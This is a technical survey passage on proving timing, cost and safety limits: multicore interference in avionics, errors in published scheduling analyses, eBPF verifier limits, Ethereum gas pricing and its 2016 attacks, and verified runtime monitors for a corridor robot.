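*Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) describes how to test avionics for these effects. Engineers first time a program alone, then time it alongside interference generators, which are small programs that overload one shared part of the processor. VanderLeest and Thompson argue that the longest time measured this way is an upper bound, because no real application would interfere more than the generators do.

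That depends on how good the generators are. In *Do Your Cores Play Nicely?*, Iorga, Sorensen and Donaldson (2018) ran a simple program on a Raspberry Pi 3 alongside a generator whose settings they had chosen from the size and layout of the cache. The program took 1.14 times as long as it did alone. After a two-hour automated search for better settings, it took 10.08 times as long. The new settings didn't correspond to any feature of the processor that they knew of, so they treat measured slowdowns as lower bounds on the worst case.

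VanderLeest and Thompson accept that nobody can test every pattern of access to every shared resource, and that processors can contain resources their makers don't document. On one customer's eight-core system, a single generator stalled the whole operating system until the engineers stopped the generator.

### Deliberate interference

An attacker who can run an ordinary program on one core can slow down programs on the other cores far more than a typical workload would. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, tested five configurations of small computers. A victim program ran on one core and used data that fitted in the shared cache, while programs on the other three cores wrote continuously to large areas of memory. On the Raspberry Pi 3, the victim took up to 346 times as long as it did alone, and image-processing benchmarks took up to 81 times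 as long.

Giving each core its own part of the cache cut the share of the victim's cache requests that missed from 20.25 to 0.32 per cent, but the victim was still about as slow. Bechtel and Yun used simulations to help identify the likely cause, a small buffer that holds data on its way from the cache to main memory. When the buffer fills up, the cache blocks all requests, even those for data it already holds. Bechtel and Yun then limited each attacking core's writes to 50 MB/s, and the victim took only 1.2 times as long as it did alone.

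Later work found the same problem in other shared parts. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) shows that directing requests at a single bank of the cache slowed a program by up to 8.7 times, again despite partitioning.

Main memory has a similar weakness. If every request to a bank needs a different row, the bank can deliver 64 bytes only about every 60 ns, or roughly 1 GB/s, however fast the memory is as a whole. In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) found that less than 0.44 GB/s of writes to one bank slowed a program by a factor of 88 on a Raspberry Pi 5, whose memory has a peak rate of 17.1 GB/s. Attacks that spread more traffic across all the banks slowed the program less.

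A limit on a core's total memory traffic can therefore hold while the delay it is meant to prevent still occurs. A safe limit would have to be low enough for the case where all the traffic goes to one bank, which would waste most of the memory's capacity the rest of the time. Sullivan and colleagues instead designed hardware that limits the traffic to each bank separately, which kept the slowdown to about 1.1 times in simulation. In November 2026, Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues reported in *SBA* slowdowns of more than 1,000 times on server processors from less than 1 GB/s of traffic. Intel's built-in bandwidth limit did not prevent them.

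### Calculating the interference

If engineers know which programs will run on the other cores, they can try to calculate how much those programs will interfere. An older method for shared caches assumes that if another core uses the same part of the cache, all the affected accesses in that stretch of the program will miss. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise method. It considers how recently the program used each piece of data and how many accesses the other core makes, since a few accesses can push only a few items out of the cache.

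Across 36 test programs, the new method reduced the estimated interference by an average of 52.31 per cent compared with the older method. The total WCET estimates fell by only 8.94 per cent because interference was often a small part of the total. Estimates for ten programs did not improve because the analysis found no interference in them.

The results are for a modelled processor with two in-order cores, where every miss in the shared cache takes 100 cycles. The method counts the extra misses another core can cause, so it doesn't cover the full buffers and busy memory banks in the attacks above, which can make each miss take much longer.

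### What aviation regulators ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses these problems in advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). It covers equipment with at least two active cores that runs software in the top three of aviation's five criticality levels. The circular describes one way to satisfy the regulations and isn't itself law. Europe's regulator, EASA, had already published its counterpart, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), which also allows other methods.

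Under the FAA circular, a manufacturer has to identify the *interference channels*, the features of the processor through which programs can affect one another, and verify that its remedies for the interference work. It also has to check that the programs' combined demands don't exceed what the processor can supply, even in the worst case. The FAA prefers tests on the real processor with all the final software installed, because a simulation is less likely to reproduce the chip's proprietary mechanisms correctly.

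A manufacturer can also aim for *robust time partitioning*, in which no program exceeds its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or busy. For parts of the processor that might still misbehave, the circular describes a safety net, a separate mechanism that detects the problem and recovers from it. The circular does not cover systems that move programs freely between cores at run time. It also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several programs at once, because regulators and industry don't yet have enough experience with it.

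This approach has allowed multicore processors into cockpits. ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024) reports the first FAA approval of a display that uses all the cores of its processor. But the evidence is weaker than a proved bound. The manufacturer can test only the channels it has found, and a test of a known channel can miss most of the slowdown, as the search by Iorga and colleagues showed.

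### When a faster step makes the run slower

The calculation for Mult adds a fixed delay for each memory request. This is safe only if delaying one request by 0.209 µs makes the whole run at most 0.209 µs longer, which isn't true of every processor.

Suppose a processor has two units, X and Y, that work at the same time. Each unit starts the first instruction that is ready and finishes it before starting another.

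| Instruction | Unit | Ready | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | at cycle 0 | 3, or 1 if its data is in the cache |
| B | Y | when A finishes | 4 |
| C | Y | at cycle 2 | 4 |
| D | X | when C finishes | 5 |

If A takes 3 cycles, C is ready before B and runs from cycle 2 to cycle 6. D then runs from 6 to 11, while B runs from 6 to 10, so the program takes 11 cycles. If A takes only 1 cycle, B starts first and occupies Y until cycle 5. C then runs from 5 to 9 and D from 9 to 14, so the program takes 14 cycles, 3 more than before, even though A was 2 cycles faster.

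This is a timing anomaly, like the one in the ColdFire processor. An analysis that assumed the slower time for A would give a limit of 11 cycles, which is too low.

A small delay can also cause a larger one. Suppose A takes 3 cycles and another core delays C by 2, so that C is ready at cycle 4. B starts at cycle 3 and occupies Y until 7, then C runs until 11 and D until 16. The 2-cycle delay makes the program 5 cycles longer.

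Ronald Graham found similar effects in the 1960s for jobs shared among identical processors. Shortening every job can make the last one finish later, though by a factor of at most 2 − 1/m on m processors. In 1999 Thomas Lundqvist and Per Stenström showed that processors that reorder instructions can have timing anomalies too.

Following both the fast and the slow case at every step can quickly produce too many combinations to analyse. Another remedy is to choose a simpler processor, but Sebastian Hahn and Jan Reineke found that even ordinary processors that run instructions in order can have anomalies. In 2018 they presented a stricter design, SIC, and proved that it has none.

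### When the mathematics is wrong

The analysis can contain a mistake even if every assumption about the hardware is true. One such mistake was in the analysis of the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects the electronic units in a car. The units share one line, called a bus. When the bus is free, the most urgent waiting message is sent first, and no other message can interrupt it.

In 1994 Ken Tindell and colleagues published a method for calculating the longest time a message could take. Companies built it into commercial tools, and carmakers used the tools to design their networks. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) showed that messages could pass the method's check and still miss their deadlines.

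The mistake shows up with just three messages, each of which takes 1 ms to send:

| Message | Urgency | Period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | highest | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| B | middle | 3.5 ms | 3.25 ms |
| C | lowest | 3.5 ms | 3.25 ms |

If all three are ready at time 0, the bus sends A, then B, then C, which finishes at 3 ms and meets its deadline. The 1994 method checked only this first C, on the assumption that it would be the slowest. But the next A becomes ready at 2.5 ms and has to wait for C to finish. The bus sends that A from 3 to 4 ms, the next B from 4 to 5, and a third A from 5 to 6. The second C becomes ready at 3.5 ms and finishes at 7 ms, so it takes 3.5 ms and misses its deadline.

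The shortcut works for tasks that can interrupt one another. When the least urgent task finishes, all the more urgent tasks have already finished, so no leftover work delays its next run. A CAN message can't be interrupted, so more urgent messages may be waiting when it finishes, and they delay its next copy.

The corrected method analyses the bus until no message of the same or higher urgency is waiting, and checks every copy of the message sent in that time. The original method is wrong only if this time exceeds the message's period. Networks with plenty of spare capacity are therefore unlikely to be affected, whereas the bus in the example is busy 97 per cent of the time.

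#### Tasks that pause themselves

The response-time equation also assumes that no task pauses partway through, for example to wait for a result from a graphics chip. Suppose an urgent task needs the processor for 4 ms in every 10 ms, and a less urgent task needs 6 ms and has a deadline of 12 ms. The equation gives the less urgent task a response time of 6 + 4 = 10 ms.

Suppose that the urgent task first waits 6 ms for the graphics chip and then runs from 6 to 10 ms. Its next run doesn't have to wait and lasts from 10 to 14 ms. If the less urgent task becomes ready at 6 ms, it can't start until 14 ms and finishes at 20 ms. It takes 14 ms and misses its deadline, even though the urgent task meets both of its own.

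Several of the methods researchers developed to account for pauses were also wrong. Chen, Nelissen and colleagues (2019), in *Many suspensions, many problems*, reviewed three decades of work and found errors in many published results. Some methods, for example, assumed that a pause could delay a task's work by no more than the length of the pause. But more urgent tasks can delay the work further, so it can run closer to the task's next run than those methods allowed.

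The errors spread as other researchers built on the flawed results. Some methods for analysing locks on multicore processors used those results because a task waiting for a lock held on another core may also pause. The review corrected earlier papers by several of its own authors.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Prosa is an attempt to prevent such mistakes. It is a library of definitions and proofs about scheduling (Cerqueira, Stutz and Brandenburg, 2016), written for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, which checks every step. For CAN, Coq would have required a proof that the first copy of a message is always the slowest, and no such proof exists.

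The computer checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but people still have to judge whether these describe a real system. Prosa's developers therefore try to keep the definitions readable. They also give concrete examples that satisfy the assumptions, because any statement can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other.

Later projects brought the proofs closer to working systems. In 2019 Xiaojie Guo and colleagues connected Prosa to RT-CertiKOS, a verified kernel, showing that the kernel's scheduler behaves as the theorem assumes. POET, a 2022 tool, produces a machine-checked proof of the response times for a particular set of tasks.

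These proofs still assume that each task's worst-case execution time is correct, so they would not reveal an error like the one in the press controller's beam check.

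## How is a limit on steps or money proved, and what does it count?

Proving a limit on running time requires knowing the longest time each instruction can take, and many chip makers don't publish those figures. An engineer can limit the number of steps without knowing anything about the hardware. The usual method is *metering*, in which a program starts with a fixed allowance, often called fuel or gas, and a meter deducts from it before each step. The program stops when too little is left for the next step.

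### The metering theorem

Suppose the allowance is R, every step costs at least c, which is more than zero, and nobody adds to the allowance during the run. After N steps, the program has spent at least N × c. The meter never lets spending pass R, so N × c ≤ R, and therefore

N ≤ ⌊R/c⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With an allowance of $100 and a minimum charge of $0.05, the program takes at most 2,000 steps. The proof doesn't depend on what the steps do, so it covers a neural network as well as a simple loop. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a version of this theorem for software agents and sets out the conditions it needs.

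The meter has to check the allowance before each step. If it charges afterwards, a program with three cents left can still take a step that costs $40.

The proof also fails if some steps, such as waiting, don't use any of the allowance, because a program could take them forever. Those steps need a separate limit. For example, if the program can take at most three of them in a row, the limit on total steps rises from 2,000 to 8,003.

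Refills have a similar effect. An allowance that returns to $100 every midnight limits the program to 2,000 steps a day but does not limit the total number of steps. If the refills total at most F, the program can take at most ⌊(R + F)/c⌋ steps.

A refund can create a cycle that costs nothing overall. Suppose a program pays $0.05 to reserve some memory and gets $0.05 back when it releases the memory. The program can then reserve and release it forever, even though every reservation has a price.

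Even without refunds, the proof needs a fixed minimum charge per step, not just a positive one. If the first step costs $50, the next $25, and each later step half as much as the one before, the program never spends its full $100 and never stops.

### Proving the cost before the run

To show that a program's allowance of steps or money is large enough for it to finish its work, an engineer has to establish, before the program runs, an upper bound on how much it will use.

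One way to prove a limit on steps is to find a *ranking function*, a whole number calculated from the program's state that never goes below zero and falls by at least 1 in every round of a loop. The loop can't run for more rounds than the number's starting value.

Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides both a and b, is a simple example. Each round replaces the pair with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and the algorithm stops when the second number is zero. The remainder is always smaller than b, so the second number is a ranking function. This guarantees that the algorithm takes at most 462 rounds when it starts from 1,071 and 462. It actually takes three, going through (462, 147) and (147, 21) to reach (21, 0).

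A quantity that falls faster gives a smaller limit on the number of rounds. When a is at least as large as b, the remainder is less than half of a, so the product of the two numbers falls by more than half each round. The product starts at 494,802, and halving that 19 times gives less than 1, so the algorithm takes at most 19 rounds.

Metering gives any program a ranking function, because the remaining allowance (counted in units of c) falls by at least 1 with each step. Without a meter, the engineer has to find a ranking function in the program itself.

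*Amortised analysis* helps when most steps take little work and a few take a lot. Suppose a controller adds sensor readings to a list that starts with room for one, and writing each reading takes 1 unit of work. Whenever the list is full, the program copies the old readings to a space twice as large, which takes 1 unit per reading copied. Over 1,000 readings, the largest step copies 512 old readings and writes a new one, for a total of 513 units. If we assumed that every step could take this much work, the limit would be 513,000 units.

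We can prove a much lower limit by allotting 3 units to every reading, using 1 to write it and saving 2. When a list of m readings is full, at least half of them have arrived since the last move, so at least m units have been saved since then, enough to copy the whole list. The savings never fall below zero, so 1,000 readings use at most 3,000 units; the actual total is 2,023.

Jan Hoffmann, Klaus Aehlig and Martin Hofmann developed ways to automate this kind of analysis, and *Resource-Aware Session Types for Digital Contracts* (2019) draws on their work to analyze programs that run on blockchains.

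An amortised limit is enough for a budget but not for a deadline, because the 513th reading still takes 513 units on its own. If a press controller had to signal the brake at that moment, the signal would wait for the copying to finish.

### How Linux checks programs before they enter the kernel

Linux's eBPF system lets administrators add small programs to the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or trace faults. An error in such a program could crash or hang the whole machine, so Linux runs a static check, the *verifier*, on each program and loads only those that pass.

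*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the verifier examines every path through the program to check that the program uses only memory it is entitled to, releases every lock and other resource it takes, and terminates.

The check also has to finish in reasonable time, so the verifier rejects a program if it would have to analyse more than a million instructions. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, explains that the verifier follows loops one round at a time. Two nested loops of 1,000 rounds each make a million rounds, so the verifier may reject them even if they are safe.

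For a simple program, this limit also bounds running time. If the verifier has traced every iteration of every loop, a run can execute at most about a million instructions, which typically takes milliseconds.

But eBPF programs can also call *helpers*, ordinary kernel functions that the verifier doesn't check. One of them, bpf_loop, runs a given function a given number of times, and the verifier doesn't have to follow every round. In *When BPF programs need to die*, Sahu and Williams nest two of these calls. The outer call runs a function 1,000 times, and each time that function uses bpf_loop to print a short message 100,000 times. The program prints 100 million messages and takes about two minutes.

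Jia, Sahu and colleagues ran a program that used nested calls to read and write random entries in a table. It ran for 800 seconds, and throughout that time it held a lock that other parts of the kernel may have to wait for. They calculated that deeper nesting could keep such a program running for millions of years.

The verifier correctly determined that these programs would eventually finish. But its limit counts the instructions it analyses, and a call to bpf_loop adds few of those, no matter how many iterations the processor has to run.

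The guarantee also depends on the verifier and the helpers being correct. In the kernel's change records for 2021 and 2022, Jia and colleagues found fixes for 40 security-related bugs, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helpers. This is a minimum, since it includes only bugs that developers had fixed. Jia and colleagues also crashed the kernel with a program that had passed the verifier. The program gave a helper a data structure containing an invalid pointer, which the verifier missed because it didn't check the structure deeply enough.

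### Stopping a program that has passed the check

The kernel can't safely kill an eBPF program that runs too long, because the program may hold a lock or memory that nothing else would release. Sahu and Williams propose replacing the program, while it runs, with a version in which helper calls do nothing unless they release resources. The program then finishes quickly and releases what it holds. This doesn't help if the delay is inside a helper's own code.

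In *Rex* (2025), Jia, Qin and colleagues presented a system that doesn't use the verifier, partly because the verifier rejects some safe programs. In the records of several eBPF projects, they found 72 changes that programmers had made to safe programs just to get them accepted. The most common was splitting a program into smaller ones.

Rex programs are written in a restricted form of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. To enforce termination, a timer on each processor core goes off at regular intervals. If a program has run longer than a threshold, the timer's code redirects it to a routine that releases its resources and exits.

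Rex uses the same value for the interval and the threshold. A program that starts just after the timer goes off can therefore run for almost twice the threshold before the timer stops it. If the program is inside a helper then, Rex waits for the helper to finish. The timer also can't interrupt programs that run while the processor is handling a hardware interrupt. A proved limit on running time would have to include the two intervals, the longest helper and the clean-up. Rex leaves out bpf_loop because Rex programs can use ordinary loops.

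A Virginia Tech thesis, *Exploring Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions* (2026), adds run-time termination to eBPF itself. It concludes that this extended eBPF and Rex both improve on the original eBPF, but balance safety, speed and the range of programs they allow differently.

Zingerman has proposed keeping the verifier but reducing the work it does on loops. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and rises by 1 each round until it reaches 1,000. The proposed analysis calculates the number of rounds from the starting value, the step and the end value. It then checks the loop for all values from 0 to 999 together, which takes two passes instead of 1,000.

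The tests covered 6,705 programs, 382 of them complex. For 89 of the complex programs, the new analysis cut the number of instructions to check by more than half. But the verifier also rejected 38 programs that had passed before, and the work is unfinished.

Faster checking could also weaken the link between the verifier's million-instruction limit and running time. If a loop of a billion rounds takes no more checking than a loop of ten, the limit no longer keeps the loop short. Linux would then need a separate limit on the number of rounds or a way to stop the program while it runs.

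### How Ethereum charges for computation

Ethereum has to work even if the people who write its programs are malicious. Many computers, called nodes, repeat each program's work to check the result, so a slow program delays all of them. Ethereum charges for every instruction in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction declares a limit on the gas it can use.

*Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) gives the gas prices at that time. An addition cost 3 gas, a multiplication or division 5, and storing a value in an empty location 20,000. A program that multiplied 2 by 3 and stored the answer used 20,014 gas, including 9 for loading the numbers. Every transaction also carried a basic charge of 21,000 gas.

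The sender also decides how much to pay for each unit of gas. The fee is the gas used times this price, so with a limit of 100,000 gas and a price of 10 billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit, the fee can't exceed 0.001 ether. This limit doesn't apply to any money that the program itself transfers.

Running out of gas can itself cause harm. If a program has to go through a list of all its users, the list may grow too long for any transaction to finish, and the money the program holds may be stuck. Perez and Livshits describe MadMax, which looks for such loops, and Gastap, which calculates an upper limit on a program's gas before it runs. If the sender allows more gas than that limit, the program can't run out, as long as Gastap used the right amount of gas for each instruction.

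### The attacks of 2016

Gas is only an estimate of the work a node does. Ethereum's designers originally set the gas charged for each instruction so that a node would process about one unit of gas per microsecond, but some instructions were much slower.

In September 2016 attackers flooded the network with transactions full of EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another program. It cost only 20 gas, although a node had to search its disk for the program. When Perez and Livshits replayed these transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, while an average one takes a few milliseconds. During the attack, the network produced blocks (batches of transactions) at less than half the previous rate.

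Another attack soon used an instruction called SUICIDE. It deletes a program and sends any remaining money to another account, which it creates if necessary. The instruction was free, so the attackers could create new accounts very cheaply and fill the nodes' memory.

Ethereum's developers responded with EIP-150, a set of new gas charges. It raised the charge for EXTCODESIZE from 20 gas to 700 and for SUICIDE from 0 to 5,000, with an extra charge for creating an account.

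These attacks didn't contradict the metering theorem. SUICIDE was free, but the instructions around it were not, so every transaction still had a limited number of steps, though the limit allowed far more work than the designers had intended.

### Comparing gas with real work

Perez and Livshits also replayed about two and a half months of transactions from 2018, after the new prices had taken effect, and timed individual instructions:

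| Instruction | Gas | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 0.08 µs |
| Multiplication | 5 | 0.10 µs |
| Division | 5 | 0.48 µs |
| BLOCKHASH | 20 | 768 µs |

Division cost the same as multiplication but took about five times as long. BLOCKHASH, which looks up the identifying code of a recent block, cost four times as much as multiplication and took nearly 8,000 times as long, because a node may have to read from disk to execute it. The time for such instructions also depends on what the node has done recently. In another test, large programs ran 24 to 33 times faster when the data they needed was already in memory, so a fixed price can't match both cases.

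In a separate comparison of transactions before and after EIP-150, the correlation between gas and newly allocated storage rose from 0.78 to 0.91, while the correlation between gas and processor time stayed at about 0.5. Perez and Livshits call processor time "completely uncorrelated" with gas, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.5. Even a correlation close to 1 wouldn't provide a limit, because an attacker can choose transactions that don't follow the pattern.

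Perez and Livshits looked for such exceptions by generating random programs of about 4,000 instructions, favouring slow instructions, and measuring how much gas each program used per second. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly combined and altered the slowest programs. After 243 generations, the resulting code took 93 seconds to use 9.9 million gas, nearly a full block at the time. An average transaction on the same machine used gas almost 200 times as fast. New blocks arrived about every 13 seconds, so a node on that machine would have fallen seven blocks behind. Perez and Livshits estimated that an attacker could cause this delay for about six US cents per second.

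They reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation in October 2019. The developers of Geth, the most widely used node software, had been improving how it reads stored data. These changes cut the time to process 10 million gas of malicious transactions from 75.6 seconds to 3.3 seconds. The transactions used as much gas as before, so the speedup came entirely from the node's software.

### The caps and new prices of 2025 and 2026

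Until recently, a single transaction could use all the gas in a block. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas (2<sup>24</sup>) per transaction. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions, found that the cap would mainly affect a small number of sophisticated users. The cap took effect on 3 December 2025 with the Fusaka upgrade, according to Tatum, a blockchain services company.

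The cap limits time only indirectly. At the slowest rate that Perez and Livshits measured, a transaction that used all 16.8 million gas would take 156 seconds, or about 6 seconds with the improved version of Geth. Prices and software have since changed, but the calculation shows how much the time can vary under the same cap.

Fusaka also set a maximum of 8,192 bits for each number that programs give to MODEXP, a built-in function for arithmetic with very large numbers. Before that, the numbers could be almost any size, which made the function hard to test.

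Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will raise the price of creating and reading stored data. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) explains that these prices last changed in 2021 and that stored data has grown a great deal since. An instruction that reads this data can therefore become slower even though the program and the instruction's price are unchanged.

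The Foundation replayed past transactions under the new prices. Most were unaffected, and most of the others only needed a higher gas limit, but some programs failed even with a much higher one. These programs typically hard-code amounts of gas, such as an allowance of 2,300 for receiving a payment. Their programmers assumed that prices would stay the same, so these limits may now stop work that used to finish.

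*Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the changes could affect up to 15,000 programs and that the main network has no date for the upgrade. A public test network is due to adopt it on 15 December 2026, according to *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026).

### One count for several resources

Even a well-chosen gas price can't match every resource an instruction uses. Some networks built on Ethereum produce a short mathematical proof that they executed their transactions correctly, so that others don't have to repeat the work. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) compares gas with the processor cycles needed to produce these proofs. The median instruction needed 369 cycles per unit of gas. MODEXP needed 2,962, while some instructions that write to storage needed about 1 or fewer. Storage takes an ordinary node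 a lot of work but adds little to the proof, so a price that fits the node's work is too high for the proving work.

*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) found that the mix of resources also changes over time and differs between networks, which supports metering several resources separately. Glamsterdam partly does this by counting the creation of stored data separately from other work.

### From a count to a time

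A limit on gas becomes a limit on time if the time for each instruction has a limit of its own. Suppose instruction i costs g<sub>i</sub> gas, takes at most t<sub>i</sub> seconds and runs n<sub>i</sub> times. The meter ensures that Σ n<sub>i</sub>g<sub>i</sub> ≤ R. Each unit of gas buys at most t<sub>i</sub>/g<sub>i</sub> seconds of work, so

total time = Σ n<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub> ≤ R × max(t<sub>i</sub>/g<sub>i</sub>)

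The instruction that takes the most time per unit of gas determines how long a program can run within a gas limit. If the average times in the table above were also the longest possible, 10 million gas would allow 0.95 seconds of division or 384 seconds of BLOCKHASH. Charging 100 times as much gas for BLOCKHASH would cut the 384 seconds to 3.84, but establishing that as a bound would require a proof that no lookup takes longer than 768 µs.

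Ethereum doesn't have such proofs. Its nodes run on many kinds of hardware, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) bases the new prices on measured performance. For a controller on a known processor, WCET analysis can sometimes provide the missing maximums, including those for any helper functions the program calls.

A limit on a count bounds time only if every counted unit has a proved maximum time, and it bounds money only if every unit has a proved maximum price. For example, if an AI agent has a budget of a million tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) and the price is at most $10 per million, the model can cost at most $10. The token budget doesn't cover paid services that the agent calls, so those need their own limit.

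## How does a time limit become a guarantee about the physical world?

To turn a limit on the time between a controller's decisions into a guarantee about a machine, we also have to show that the machine can't do any harm before the next decision. The light curtain's position ensures this for a single stop. For a machine that keeps moving, we have to show it for every round of the control loop.

### A robot that must not hit an obstacle

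Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give such an argument for a small robot driving along a corridor. Let d be the distance to the obstacle ahead, V the robot's top speed and ε the control period, which is the longest time allowed between two decisions. The controller follows one rule:

- If d ≥ εV, it may choose any speed v from 0 to V.
- Otherwise it must stop.

The model assumes that the obstacle stays still and that the robot changes speed instantly. Let t be the time since the last decision. The proof uses this invariant:

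d ≥ v(ε − t)

It means that the robot has enough room to continue at its present speed until the next decision is due.

Just after a decision, t is zero, so we need d ≥ vε. If the robot is driving, this holds because the rule ensures that d ≥ εV, and v is at most V. If it has stopped, v is zero and we need only d ≥ 0, which was true when the round began. Between decisions, d and v(ε − t) both fall at the rate v, so d ≥ v(ε − t) stays true. Since t never exceeds ε, v(ε − t) never drops below zero, and neither does d. The next round therefore also begins with d ≥ 0, and the argument repeats.

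With a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control period of 220 ms, εV is 5.5 cm. A robot exactly 5.5 cm from the obstacle is allowed to drive at full speed, and it reaches the obstacle just as the controller makes its next decision and stops it. If that cycle takes 400 ms instead, the robot would need 10 cm of clear space, so it hits the obstacle at full speed after 220 ms. A shorter cycle is safe because the robot travels less far between decisions.

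Bohrer and colleagues wrote the proof in *differential dynamic logic*, a language that can describe both a program and the motion of a physical system. In this logic, the claim about the robot is

(d ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 and ε ≥ 0) → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

Here ctrl is the controller's rule, and plant is the motion, described by the differential equation d′ = −v for at most ε seconds. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". Because ctrl leaves the choice of speed open, the proof covers every controller that follows the rule, however it chooses a speed. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. For models this simple, it can usually complete the proof once a person supplies the invariant.

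### Checking the real system against the model

The real controller may break the rule, and the real robot may not move as the equation describes. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a safety proof into checks that a computer can make while the system runs.

ModelPlex checks whether the model allows the change between two successive states of the system. Checking only whether d is above zero would be useless, because by the time that check failed, the robot would have hit the obstacle. In the logic, the ModelPlex check becomes a claim that at least one run of the model connects the two states. The theorem prover simplifies this claim in advance, removing the loops, choices and differential equations until only arithmetic comparisons remain. These comparisons depend on measurements that don't exist until the system runs, so they become the monitor. If the measurements satisfy them,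 the proof for that step is complete and the safety theorem applies to it.

For the robot, this produces two monitors. The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the motors. It accepts a speed of zero at any time, and a speed between 0 and V only if d ≥ εV. If a command fails this check, the fallback replaces it with a stop. The main controller can therefore be any program, as in Simplex, an older design that pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one.

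The *plant monitor* checks the sensor readings after the robot has moved. It requires that no more than ε has passed since the last decision and that the new distance is at least v(ε − t). The check uses a minimum distance because real readings always differ slightly from the exact distance given by the equation. At 25 cm/s, 200 ms after the last decision, any reading of 0.5 cm or more passes.

If the controller monitor rejects a command, stopping is provably safe as long as the physical model holds. A failed plant monitor check is more serious, because the robot's behavior no longer matches the model and the safety proof no longer applies. VeriPhy's control loop then exits and hands over to user-written code, which can try to stop the robot but is not guaranteed to succeed.

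The plant monitor runs in the same loop, so it would detect a 400 ms cycle only at the end of the cycle. The robot could have hit the obstacle 180 ms earlier. A separate timer in the motor electronics could prevent this by cutting the speed to zero after 220 ms.

#### How far reality may stray

Mitsch and Platzer can extend the guarantee to some systems that depart from the model, but only if the size of the departure has a known limit. A *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would keep the system safe for the next control period even if the plant departed from the model by that much. Suppose the robot might move up to 20 per cent faster than commanded. At full speed it could travel 6.6 cm in 220 ms, so the prediction monitor would reject full speed at 5.5 cm.

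If a command passes this check and the plant stays within the limit, the system is still safe when the next readings arrive. Even if those readings no longer fit the ideal model, the fallback starts from a safe state. If the plant can deviate from the model without limit, no safety guarantee is possible, because the system might do anything between one reading and the next.

Engineers can also build expected errors into the model, so that ordinary noise doesn't keep setting off the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer show this for a water tank whose controller sets the inflow f once per control period ε. If the tank can hold m litres and now holds x, the controller must choose f ≤ (m − x)/ε. A 100-litre tank that holds 95 litres, with a control period of 5 seconds, can take at most 1 litre per second.

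Now suppose that the level reading may be wrong by 1 litre, the real flow may be 10 per cent higher than the chosen flow, and the controller's clock may run 5 per cent slow. The highest safe flow is then

(100 − 95 − 1)/(1.1 × 5) × 0.95 ≈ 0.69 litres per second

In the worst case, the tank really holds 96 litres and water enters at 0.76 litres per second for 5.26 seconds, which adds the remaining 4 litres. The wider model extends the guarantee to more real tanks, but the controller has to fill them more slowly.

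### From the model to machine code

The proof for the robot is about a model that uses exact real numbers and leaves some choices open, and a processor can't execute either directly. VeriPhy turns the model into machine code in three steps, each with its own proof.

1. KeYmaera X generates a *sandbox*, a control loop that contains the untrusted controller, the two monitors and the fallback. It also proves that the sandbox is safe whenever the plant monitor is satisfied.
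2. VeriPhy replaces each real number with two 32-bit integers, one no higher than the true value and one no lower. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the distance is somewhere between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, for example, the sandbox can't tell whether it is at least 5.5 cm, so it stops the robot. A proof in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, shows that whatever is true of the intervals is also true of the real numbers.
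3. VeriPhy expresses the sandbox as a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler comes with a proof of correctness. The compiler produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors. A third prover, HOL4, supplies the proof that the compiled program behaves as the sandbox does.

An error in KeYmaera X could undermine the first step. Bohrer and colleagues therefore wrote a separate program to recheck its proofs and verified that program in Isabelle/HOL. The program rechecks the proof for the robot in 6.5 seconds.

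A good deal remains in the trusted base:

- The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, have to be sound. The researchers also translated definitions from one to the other by hand.
- The proof checker relies on a simple, unverified program to read the proofs, and it takes facts about real arithmetic as given.
- The untrusted controller must not be able to alter the sandbox's memory.
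- The compiler's own assumptions, including those about the processor, must hold.
- The drivers for the sensors and motors must do what their specifications require.

The last condition is hard to meet. The theorem about the CakeML program assumes exact sensor readings, but the test robot's laser sensor gave distances that were wrong by up to 3 cm and detected only about 94 per cent of obstacles. The researchers left a safety margin of about 3 cm for sensor and motor errors, but the proof doesn't show that this is enough, and no margin helps with an obstacle the sensor misses.

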